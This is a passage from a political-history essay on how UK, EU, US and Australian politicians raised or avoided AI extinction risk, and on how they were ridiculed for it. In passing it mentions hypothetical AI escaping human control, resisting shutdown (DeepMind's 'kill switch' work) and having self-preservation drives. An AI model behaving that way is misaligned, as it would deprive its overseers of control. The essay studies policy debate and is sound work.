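The MPs then heard a different view from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. Blackwood asked him how close general-purpose machines were, this time without a joke. He said AI researchers had given even odds in surveys of human-level AI at some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. Blackwood repeated the 10% figure and asked the other witness, a campaigner on autonomous weapons, about Hawking's claim that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Chris Green,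 a Conservative MP, asked how anyone would align a system's values with "our moral codes", which is close to how researchers describe the problem. When Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on verifying what learning systems would do, Cotton-Barratt said the main trouble was that "not enough people are doing it".

Cotton-Barratt did not use the word "extinction" at the hearing, although his institute studied the subject, and he attributed the strongest language to Hawking. He told the MPs that it was too early for a definitive answer to the long-term questions and that legislators "should not be trying to create one". He asked them to write near-term rules that would survive "quite radical improvements" in AI, and said that reasonable people disagreed about how hard it would be to make machines act in human interests. He may have chosen mild words for his audience, as one of Nathan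 and Hyams's interviewees preferred to do, or he may have been unsure. Either way, some of the mildness came from him, so the MPs had less to soften.

### What the MPs printed

The committee's report appeared in October 2016. In paragraph 6 of the introduction, the MPs wrote that nobody had yet developed general AI and that experts disagreed about when, or whether, anyone would. They ended the paragraph by quoting the 2014 article in which Hawking and his colleagues wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". A committee anxious to avoid sounding like science fiction would probably have cut this. But the MPs did not explain why it would be such a mistake, and in the next paragraph they turned to the definition of a robot.

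The MPs also used evidence about the distant future to support points about the present. In paragraph 65 they quoted Cotton-Barratt's praise for a "small but growing research community looking into these questions", in which Britain led the world. At the hearing, "these questions" meant how very powerful AI might transform society and how to make good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In the report, the phrase follows a sentence about "good robotics and AI governance practices", so it seems to refer to governance in general. In paragraph 72 they called Britain "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI".

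The MPs did something similar in paragraph 59. Cotton-Barratt had said that transformative AI "deserves attention" even if it is "still some decades off". They cited his answer to support their claim that AI's ethical and legal problems deserved attention now, but their reasons were that driverless cars and computers that help with cancer prognosis had already arrived, and that the same problems would arise in other fields. They conceded that some "more transformational impacts" might be decades away. So they gave timing as their reason for concentrating on the near term, but neither the introduction nor the chapter on ethics includes the survey dates Cotton-Barratt had given them.

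The Future of Humanity Institute and Price's centre had also sent a joint submission with two other organizations concerned with existential risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. In their chapter on ethics, the MPs took from it the idea of a "Warnock-Style" commission, modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. They cited Price's submission in the introduction, in a footnote to the statement that general AI did not exist yet. They too opened the report with Turing, quoting his 1950 hope that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but they left out his expectation that the machines would take control, which Price had quoted to them.

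The MPs' section headed "Safety and Control" covers testing, transparency, bias and privacy. They treated loss of control as an engineering problem. They mentioned press reports that Google DeepMind, the London AI company, was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system without it learning to prevent them. They also cited a new paper on AI safety by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. An annex records a visit by three members to DeepMind, where the company's founders discussed safety. Someone who knew the field could have recognized the larger worry behind this work, but the MPs did not state it explicitly.

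Price had asked for a standing body focused "explicitly on long-term issues", because he thought short-term concerns would otherwise always push them aside. The MPs' main recommendation, in paragraph 73, was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study "recent and potential developments", but they did not require it to consider the long term. The commission would advise on any regulation of AI needed to set "limits to its progression", a phrase broad enough to cover a halt to superintelligence. The MPs listed testing, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the key issues, and thought it "too soon" to regulate the field as a whole.

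Fear of ridicule could have produced a report like this, but so could ordinary committee work. A select committee tries to get the government of the day to act, so its members pick evidence that supports recommendations ministers could carry out. The witness most concerned about the long term had also told them not to legislate for it yet. How they reused the evidence shows that they thought of long-term risk as background. It is hard to conclude more without a draft or a note from the staff.

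In *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the press release for the Science and Technology Committee's report, interim chair Tania Mathias said that AI had "some way to go" before it matched the robots in *Star Wars*. She added that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". Her point was again about timing. She began her remarks with the film, so the committee was probably not trying to keep films away from the report. She probably expected *Star Wars* to interest journalists, and its best-known robots are friendly.

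The government published its reply on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day, the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to find "the soundest regulation" for AI, and mentioned the technology's use in phones, smart meters and toys.

### The Lords committee

The House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its sister organization, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both sent evidence. Committee members later met academics from the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge.

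Parliamentarians could also hear the case for worrying about superintelligence in person. On 19 July 2017, three weeks after the Lords committee was appointed, two informal cross-party groups held a meeting on long-term AI risk. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a record of the meeting, lists the astronomer Lord Rees as chair. The speakers included Nick Bostrom, whose book had alarmed Musk, and Ed Felten, the former White House official who criticized the idea of a singularity. They discussed the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" Such groups have no official standing, so less was at stake, but the meeting had a respected peer as chair and speakers from both sides, which suggests that the subject was not taboo in Parliament.

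The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was blunter than the MPs had been. In the summary of *AI in the UK* (2018), it called many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" (p. 6). It said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". In paragraph 16 it gave a reason based on evidence, citing the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge to support its statement that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI.

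The peers' complaint about films opens the second chapter, in paragraph 39. They wrote that popular culture's picture of AI was "light-years away" from reality, and that people might be forgiven for imagining a humanoid robot "with or without murderous intentions". They were right about the AI of 2018. But they were comparing films with AI's "present capability", whereas Bostrom and Price were worried about machines that nobody had built yet. A reader could easily have taken the mockery of the robot as an answer to Bostrom and Price's argument.

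In paragraphs 43 and 44 the peers reported why many researchers disliked such talk. The researchers said that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of AI, and that attention to "threats which are still remote", such as superintelligence, distracted from more immediate ones. They wanted the public to hear a more positive account, and feared hostility like that towards genetically modified crops. This openly stated concern about tone was nearly the opposite of fear of ridicule, because the researchers worried that people would believe the warnings and turn against the technology. Warman had shown a similar concern in 2016, when he told witnesses that he wanted to get people behind "this brave new world" and then corrected himself because "that is the wrong phrase to use".

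The peers qualified the researchers' view by recording other witnesses who blamed AI developers for the hype, and by recommending that the government not try to promote "an entirely positive view" of AI. They also mentioned that many computer scientists preferred the term "machine learning", partly because it was less likely to mislead the public, but they kept "artificial intelligence" despite its "difficult baggage". If they had been very afraid of sounding like science fiction, they would probably have chosen "machine learning".

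Some of what the peers heard supported taking general AI seriously. According to a note at the back of the report, eight members visited DeepMind and heard that the company wanted to build "the world's first general purpose learning machine", and that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. Two months later, in Cambridge, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory told members that AI was overhyped, though he thought software development was being transformed. The peers' own history of the field described decades in which researchers made large promises, failed to keep them, and lost the confidence of funders. The peers concluded that "a note of caution" would be wise. Given that history, disbelief in general AI must have looked like good judgment to them, even without any fear of embarrassment.

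In June, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) wrote to Clement-Jones welcoming the report as "well-informed and responsibly sensitive" to AI's implications. When the Lords debated it that November, the minister who replied described the reviews the government had commissioned and the AI council it was setting up, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). Lord Suri cited *The Terminator* during the debate; Skynet, the AI in that film, had already come up in the Commons.

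Clement-Jones's later remarks offer a partial check on motive. In *Superintelligent AI*, a Lords debate on a proposed moratorium, Clement-Jones (2026) said that he was "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory" and that no method existed to control AI smarter than people. He said many experts thought superintelligence could arrive within five to ten years. He mentioned his committee's report only to complain that nobody had followed its advice to imitate the Warnock inquiry. He did not say that he or his colleagues had been privately worried in 2018. Saying so in 2026 would have made them look far-sighted, so his silence is mild evidence that they had meant what they wrote and that he changed his mind as the forecasts shortened. However, the speech was short and about something else, and he may not have thought the history worth including.

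### Washington and Strasbourg

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in the same week of October 2016 as the MPs' report. The White House report described the danger more fully, setting out Good's scenario of an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines that could end human control. But it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

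Part of the reason was timing, since they agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. They also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, and fund research on the longer-term ones. An official who accepted this could fully believe in the danger and still have no separate policy on it. The argument was also convenient, because they didn't have to decide whether the fears were right. Felten helped to lead the White House's work on AI that year, and his later articles against the singularity suggest that at least one person behind the report was sincerely sceptical.

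Barack Obama discussed the same fear that autumn in an interview with *WIRED*. He brought up science fiction himself, describing machines that outgrow people and decide they have no use for them. His impression from his science advisers was that this was still a fairly long way off. He joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord, and said he worried more about an algorithm that someone had told to break into the nuclear codes. So a sitting president could raise the subject in a national magazine, though he softened it with a joke and gave his advisers' timetable as the reason not to act. He was also in his last months in office and could not run again, whereas Hillary Clinton's staff, who dreaded her talking about robots, were trying to win an election.

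Unlike the other cases, the European Parliament's includes a draft that can be compared with the final text. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, produced a draft report on legal rules for robots. One of its opening clauses stated that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". It warned that, without preparation, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation, to be in charge of its own destiny and even "to ensure the survival of the species". The resolution Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect, but moved it to "the long-term" and dropped the warning.

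Somebody therefore softened the passage, as the embarrassment theory predicts. But the members kept a reference to Asimov's laws and the opening sentence, which traces the dream of intelligent machines through Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. If they had wanted to cut whatever sounded like fiction, they would surely have cut these first. They may have found extinction embarrassing but considered Frankenstein only a literary reference, or they may have thought the forecast of "a few decades" too confident. A clause about the survival of the species is also hard to get through a large and divided assembly, whatever its members privately think. The adopted text gives no reason for the change, but it still says that humans must keep control over intelligent machines at all times.

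The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission's leaders opened the report by warning that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", with China as the main rival. Official writing about AI could evidently be dramatic when the threat was another country. Governments were familiar with that kind of danger and already had budgets and departments for it, and few people would have ridiculed a commission for describing it.

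### Britain's 2021 strategy

The British government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 is the clearest exception. Its section on governance says, without a joke or a mention of any film, that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring to Britain and the world. The strategy also gives the government the task of working out what the public sector could do to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

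The strategy doesn't identify who wrote the sentence. Dominic Cummings is an obvious candidate, but he had left Downing Street in November 2020, and in June 2021 he was still complaining that the government neglected AGI. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had joked about Terminators at the United Nations in 2019, though that doesn't make him the source. By 2021 the Oxford and Cambridge research centres had been sending evidence to Parliament for five years, and officials who had read it could have written the line without a politician's prompting. A national strategy normally passes through several departments before publication, so colleagues who could have struck the sentence out as silly either didn't object to it or didn't notice it.

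The line seems to have drawn no well-known mockery, and little attention except from people already worried about AI. It was one sentence in a long plan for making Britain a leading AI power, and no minister had to defend it at a town hall. Like the congressional directive in Nathan and Hyams's study, it was safe partly because few people would read it. It also did not commit the government to any particular law or limit on AI development. But it appeared fourteen months before ChatGPT, so at least some British officials put the worry in print before advances in the technology had made it respectable.

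## What happened to politicians who raised the subject in public?

The 2021 British strategy included a sentence about AGI, but no minister had to say it aloud. A politician who talks about AI catastrophe in front of reporters takes a bigger risk. The best test of whether the ridicule was real is how the press and colleagues treated the few who did. It matters who laughed and at what, because people also mock politicians for clumsy jokes, factual mistakes and bad timing.

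### Johnson's Terminators

On 24 September 2019 Boris Johnson gave his first speech as prime minister to the United Nations General Assembly. Hours earlier the UK Supreme Court had ruled that his suspension of Parliament was unlawful, and opponents were calling on him to resign. The hall was largely deserted because he spoke so late in the evening. Early in the speech he discussed surveillance and data, including a mattress that monitors its owner's nightmares. Johnson (2019), in *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, then asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the elderly or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He immediately went on to ask whether synthetic biology would repair people's livers or put "terrifying limbless chickens" on their tables.

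This was a thin warning about superintelligence. Johnson gave the Terminators half a sentence and mentioned their time travel, which no researcher worries about. He then compared fear of technology to the myth of Prometheus and to the belief in 1829 that the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's *Rocket*, and said he totally rejected "this anti-scientific pessimism". A listener could fairly have concluded that he thought the Terminators were a joke. He was more serious elsewhere in the speech, where he said that people had controlled their earlier inventions but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". He also called for common global principles to guide new technology and invited the delegates to a summit in London.

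The Associated Press called the speech "astonishing" and "a caffeinated screed". Its story first listed his oddest lines and then what he had avoided, including the court ruling, but it also described his two futures accurately. Agence France-Presse, in a story that Dawn ran as *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), reported "laughs and baffled looks" from delegates and said that he had "struck a light tone on a serious subject". It linked laughter to only one particular line, a joke about Brexit, so there is no evidence that the delegates laughed at the Terminators.

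Technology sites were crueller. Gizmodo wrote that Johnson had "the cadence of a third grader delivering a book report" and called the Terminator passage the weirdest part of the speech. It wondered whether he was distracting people from his troubles at home or was "sincerely worried about time travelling deathbots". Tangermann, in *5 Insane Quotes From Boris Johnson’s Bizarre UN Speech About Tech*, called the speech "unhinged", but his only complaint about the Terminators was that their eyes should be red. The other four of his five quotations were about other things, such as Alexa and the chickens.

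Most of this mockery targeted Johnson's style and his apparent attempt to change the subject. A speech about fisheries would probably have looked like an evasion that night too. Only the "deathbots" line presents the danger itself as absurd, and Johnson had invited it by mentioning time travel. The speech did him no visible harm. He won a general election by a large majority less than three months later, and his resignation in 2022 had nothing to do with AI. An adviser might still have learned from the coverage that one joke about Terminators could lead reporters to put a proposal for global rules well down the story.

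### Robots in Strasbourg

Mady Delvaux, who wrote the European Parliament's report on robots, had raised the danger more directly. In January 2017, around the time the legal affairs committee approved her report, she told the website EurActiv that without rules such as a kill switch, humanity could face an "apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters". The Journal's *Robots should be given legal status as 'electronic persons'* repeated the remark without sarcasm, though beneath a picture credited to 20th Century Fox. The *Daily Mail* used three pictures of the Terminator and put a "Terminator-style rise of the machines" in its headline. The pictures were silly, but the headline presented the politicians as giving a warning and did not mock them.

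A different proposal, to consider giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons", attracted the most attention. A roboticist who liked much of the report wrote in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) that it was "a great shame" that most of the coverage had led with personhood.

Some of Delvaux's colleagues did use science fiction as a criticism. She opened the debate on 15 February by assuring members that robots and AI were not science fiction, according to the European Parliament's record, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017). Kaja Kallas, who later became prime minister of Estonia, said people who thought about robots "in terms of Star Wars and Terminator" got them wrong. Dita Charanzová, a Czech member, said it was wrong to mix science fiction with real problems such as liability, and that legislators should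 "keep our vision closer to the ground". Both were polite and gave reasons. They were mainly defending the robotics industry against new taxes and strict rules. Virginie Rozière, from Delvaux's own political group, called the report courageous and said it might have been more comfortable to look away.

Delvaux talked to the chamber about liability, data protection and a universal basic income, but did not say that robots might turn on their masters. She may have expected members to laugh, or she may simply have kept to the resolution she wanted them to pass, which also left out her draft's warning about the survival of the species. The dispute over personhood lasted much longer than the jokes. Agence Europe reported that in April 2018, after 162 experts had criticized her report in an open letter, she was still explaining that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights.

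### Sherman's long campaign

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, is a clearer test case because he has raised the danger repeatedly since 2000 and plainly means it. In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman 2007), he made no effort to avoid sounding like science fiction. "We are going to live in a science fiction movie," he said, "we just don't know which one." He called intelligence beyond the human level "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons" and argued that clever computers would help people build cleverer ones. He worried most about a machine with ambition, meaning a survival instinct and a desire to affect the world. As an illustration, he said that his pet mouse cared whether he turned it off, but his washing machine didn't seem to. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop useful computers that lacked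 self-awareness, "or at least ambition".

Brad Sherman was mocked after he told the House Science Committee that a computer might exceed human intelligence in about 25 years, and that some researchers should work on keeping such machines free of self-awareness and ambition. The Washington gossip blog Wonkette ran an item titled *Brad Sherman*, with the subtitle "Protecting Your Family From the Robot Menace". It called the committee the "goofiest" in Congress and suggested that if Sherman wanted robots without self-awareness, ambition or intelligence, he should get them elected to Congress. Sherman had made no obvious blunder, so the idea itself must have struck the writer as funny. But the item was only a few lines long, and its punchline was about Congress. The account it quoted, from the trade publication *Inside Higher Ed*, had reported his remarks without a joke.

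Raising the subject did not end Sherman's career. He chaired a House subcommittee on nonproliferation and was still in Congress in June 2026, though he represents a safely Democratic area and could look eccentric without much risk of losing his seat. In a speech to the House in April 2023, he said "Let us not build Skynet" and proposed spending a tenth of all AI research money on preventing and monitoring for self-awareness, volition and ambition in AI systems (Sherman, 2023, *Issues of the Day*). He now placed the danger in the second half of the century, later than in his earlier forecasts, although the release of ChatGPT had just led many other people to think it was closer.

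Congressman Brad Sherman's colleagues mostly ignored him. He told the House that the country had "squandered at least 23 years". In June 2026 he complained to graduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, that nobody had addressed the existential threat "despite my consistent efforts" (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). He also said that someone had advised him not to mention AI in the speech. He didn't say why, and by 2026 the reason may have been that graduates were worried about jobs and tired of hearing about AI.

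A few days later, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Sherman (2026) asked Congress to declare that the government should work with AI companies on research into controlling self-awareness, self-preservation and self-replication. He had been raising the subject for a quarter of a century and was still asking only for a statement of opinion. Sherman resembles the legislator in Granovetter's model who speaks regardless of what the others do, and for most of those years hardly anyone in Congress followed him.

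### One week in March 2023

On 26 March 2023, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" although nobody had programmed it to. "Something is coming," he added. "We aren't ready." Researchers were scathing. Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that "every sentence is incorrect". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that the posts were "perpetuating fear-mongering", though he thought Murphy's concern was sincere.

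The press also mocked Murphy. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* said he "should have kept this one in the drafts". Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t Decide to Do Anything* grouped him with politicians who, it joked, had considered banning TikTok because it used Wi-Fi. Gizmodo (2023) said in a subheading that his argument was "full of shit".

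Murphy was treated more harshly than Johnson or Sherman, but he had made a mistake. Mitchell (2023), in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, explained that nothing inside ChatGPT decided to do anything, and that its training data included plenty of text about chemistry. Murphy was partly right, since no engineer had written the rules of chemistry into the program, but his phrase "decided to teach itself" was misleading. Some of his critics also objected to the subject itself, saying that talk of a coming disaster distracted people from present problems such as companies' use of personal data.

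Murphy said that the critics wanted to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology by ridiculing us". This shows that a senator thought at the time that ridicule could deter politicians from acting on AI. He also insisted that he was "not talking about AI going rogue and destroying humanity". That was probably true rather than a retreat from criticism, because he explained that he was worried about people handing so many human functions over to AI. Mitchell wrote that his accusation made her feel "terrible, and somewhat angry", since many of the people correcting him also wanted stricter rules for AI companies. These critics may have discouraged other politicians without meaning to.

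Murphy kept speaking publicly about AI. *TIME100 AI 2025* (Perrigo, 2025) described him as "a rising star" among Democrats and one of the few members of Congress who spoke out about it. By then he was talking mainly about jobs, and he expected the subject to be "good politics" for whichever party took it seriously.

On Thursday of the same week, 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI at the White House. He first cited a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, soberly described the administration's existing principles for AI. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), marks no laughter at this point.

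Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just published the warning in *TIME*. When Doocy asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?", the room laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too and told him his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place". He asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", but she soon returned to how dramatic he was being, which drew more laughter, and ended with "Thank you for the drama." The next reporter went back to the subject of an American journalist detained by Russia, calling it "a little more serious topic".

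Doocy's delivery explains some of the laughter. His question was a deadpan understatement, and in the transcript the first laugh comes after it, not after Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die. Jean-Pierre had also laughed a few minutes earlier at a question about baseball. But Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* reports some laughter directly after the prediction, before Doocy asked his question. Both Mediaite and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, got the day of the briefing wrong, so the transcript is more reliable, although the transcriber might have merged two laughs into one.

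Even in the transcript's version, the joke depended on the prediction that everyone would die. The understatement was funny because the audience found that idea outlandish, or at least too large to discuss in that room. Nobody had laughed at the open letter's warning of serious danger. An official watching would have learned that AI risk was an acceptable topic at the White House, but that mentioning extinction still drew laughter.

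The exchange isn't an example of a politician suffering for speaking out. Doocy was a reporter, and Mediaite gave him credit for making the room laugh. Jean-Pierre, the only official involved, was avoiding the subject. When Fox News asked her whether the White House was concerned about the rapid development of AI, she referred the question to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later. Mitchell thought the exchange was one of the worst moments of the week because it had spread Yudkowsky's warning, not because people had laughed at it.

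### Politicians who escaped

Andrew Leigh, a Labor member of the Australian Parliament, published a book on existential risk in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* he adopted the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction within a century. The largest single danger in that estimate was AI that escapes human control, at one in ten. Leigh's claims were much starker than anything Johnson or Murphy said.

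Reviewers took Leigh seriously. In Australian Book Review's *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (2022), Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, wrote that the figures in Leigh's book were "certainly not incredible", though he wanted a better explanation of the method. He agreed with Leigh that the world needed common principles for programming superintelligent computers, and eventually an enforceable treaty. *Is AI superintelligence a threat to humanity*, an interview in Information Age, a magazine for computing professionals, let Leigh set out the problem without teasing him. He had written that nobody could stop a superintelligence that had learned to improve itself, so people had to build "the guardrails before the highway". The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What’s the worst that could happen?* even promoted the book as a blend of four films, including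 *The Matrix*. When Labor won the election in May 2022, Leigh became an assistant minister.

Leigh had several advantages over Johnson. He was a former economics professor and had a whole book to make his case. He discussed AI alongside pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, which readers already accepted as real dangers. His audience was also small and friendly. Evans, who came from the same party, remarked that AI as a threat to human existence had alarmed only "a handful of afficionados". Newspapers that hadn't noticed the book couldn't ridicule it, so Leigh's good reception doesn't show how they would have treated a minister who made the same argument in a speech.

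Lord Rees, the politician who chaired the 2017 meeting on long-term AI risk in Parliament, also seems not to have suffered for raising the subject. He had been warning about new technologies since his 2003 book *Our Final Century* and had co-founded the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. But he was Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society, and a member of the House of Lords for life. Like Barack Obama at the time of his *WIRED* interview, he had no election ahead of him. If ridicule were damaging, the first people to speak would tend to be those with little to lose, although such people speak more freely about most subjects.

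### How large was the penalty?

The politicians who were mocked suffered at most some embarrassing headlines, and none seems to have lost an election, an office or a promotion over AI. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, wrote in *The New York Times* in January 2023 that AI freaked him out. By July 2026 he was the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. He was "still freaked out", according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

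The timing also weakens the claim that ridicule kept officials quiet before 2023. Murphy's critics and the laughter at the White House came after ChatGPT, so they cannot have deterred anyone in the previous decade. An official in early 2022 could have pointed to the headlines about Johnson, the tabloid pictures with Delvaux's report, a blog's joke about Sherman, and the MPs who teased Graham Stringer about Skynet. Of these politicians, only Sherman had plainly argued that superintelligence was a danger and been joked about for it.

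The penalty may have been larger than the press coverage suggests. A party leader who passes over a colleague for seeming odd doesn't announce the reason, and the politicians who would have suffered most had the strongest incentive to say nothing. A few examples can also be enough to make people afraid. An aide deciding whether to keep a paragraph in a speech would probably remember the pink-eyed Terminators and was unlikely to have heard of Leigh's book.

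There are too few cases in more than twenty years to estimate how often a warning led to mockery. None involves a serving minister who gave a plain, serious speech about extinction before 2023, the case a nervous adviser would most have wanted to know about.

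## How do politicians and advisers avoid sounding like science fiction?

Since 2023, officials and the people who lobby them have used duller terms for superintelligence, apologized before mentioning it, quoted someone eminent, or avoided mentioning it. Fear of ridicule could explain all these habits, but most also have a more ordinary explanation.

### Duller words

One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees preferred to call work on global catastrophes "tail end risk mitigation". The phrase comes from statistics, where the tail of a distribution contains the rare and extreme outcomes. It is unlikely to draw ridicule, but a minister could also hear it without realizing that one of those outcomes is human extinction.

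The British government chose the term "frontier AI". In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. The term describes how advanced a system is without implying anything about whether people could control it. But officials also needed a term to distinguish a few very capable models from ordinary software, and "superintelligence" would not have worked because no such system existed.

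Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used the word "existential" but widened its meaning to include harms to individuals. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, she acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity's existence, then asked whether it was not also "existential for him" when an elderly man lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She was arguing that present harms deserved as much attention as future ones, so this was more likely a disagreement about priorities than an evasion.

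In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A few days earlier the new US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Britain had reasons to stay close to Washington. "Security" also suggests hackers and weapons, which governments already have departments to deal with. Fear of sounding like science fiction is a poor explanation for the change, because the word "safety" does not usually bring robots to mind.

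Jack Clark of Anthropic chose his words carefully when he testified to a House committee in June 2025. He spoke of "powerful AI", which he thought companies could build by late 2026 or early 2027, and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a data center". The comparison conveys enormous ability without evoking robots. But geniuses sound like an asset, and listeners have to infer that the AI, like a country, may have its own interests. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Clark said many helpful things at the hearing but "constantly pulled back from the brink". Mowshowitz believes Anthropic knows the situation is worse than it admits and considers hiding this good strategy. That is a guess about Anthropic's motives, though Clark had promised three months earlier to be more forthright.

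### Apologizing first

Graham Stringer apologized in 2016 before asking about Skynet, and Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, did something similar in a speech in October 2023. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this, and added, "I don't want to be alarmist." He may have been protecting himself from mockery, but he may also have meant it. Someone who sincerely thought the danger unlikely would say much the same thing, and Sunak did say that some experts thought it would never happen.

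In 2025, an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, with the disclaimer "not like the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance replied that he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause if the US did. Ruling out Skynet in the question made it harder for Vance to answer with a joke.

Senator Ted Cruz was less careful when he asked Elon Musk, a guest on his podcast, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Both exchanges appear in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of Soares's friends found Cruz dismissive, but Soares thought the senator was at least starting to consider the danger. The wording allows either reading, so a politician can use it to get an answer and still say later that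 he was joking.

Other speakers mention science fiction only to deny the resemblance. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a legislator who told a committee that human-level AI was "very far from science fiction" and that the committee's latest witnesses had predicted it within one to three years. The legislator was using the comparison to make the warning more urgent, not to apologize for it, so simply counting references to science fiction in speeches would be a bad way to measure embarrassment.

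By 2026 some advocates were apologizing for hype rather than for sounding like science fiction. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, describes meetings with ministers' advisers in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). When he brought up Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, the advisers asked, "isn't it just hype?" He would concede that Anthropic was very good at marketing and that the claims about raw capabilities were somewhat inflated, then insist that "the underlying trend is real". The advisers seem to have been less afraid of being associated with science fiction than of falling for a company's advertising.

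### Quoting someone else

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the European Parliament the one-sentence statement on extinction that leading AI scientists and company heads had signed in May. Sunak quoted the same sentence six weeks later. Quoting it let them report that well-qualified people were worried without making a prediction of their own, and anyone who ridiculed the idea would also be ridiculing the signatories.

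American politicians often cite others more loosely. Speakers quoted on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website refer to "people that say it takes over", to "very, very knowledgeable people", and to "really thoughtful people, like Dr. Hinton". The first phrase doesn't commit the speaker to any position. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, became even safer to cite after he won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

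Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, relied on a more official source. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he used the International AI Safety Report to introduce the idea that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Dozens of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had written the report for a group of governments. They disagreed about loss of control, and some thought it implausible, so a minister who cited the report could raise the subject without taking a side.

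Politicians also quote experts on vaccines and climate change, and a minister with no scientific training who said on his own authority that machines might escape human control would deserve some suspicion. The method was not new, since Nicola Blackwood had quoted both Musk and Hawking to witnesses in 2016. By 2023 she could have quoted people who had built the technology, which would have given sceptical officials a stronger reason to listen and nervous officials better protection from sounding like science fiction.

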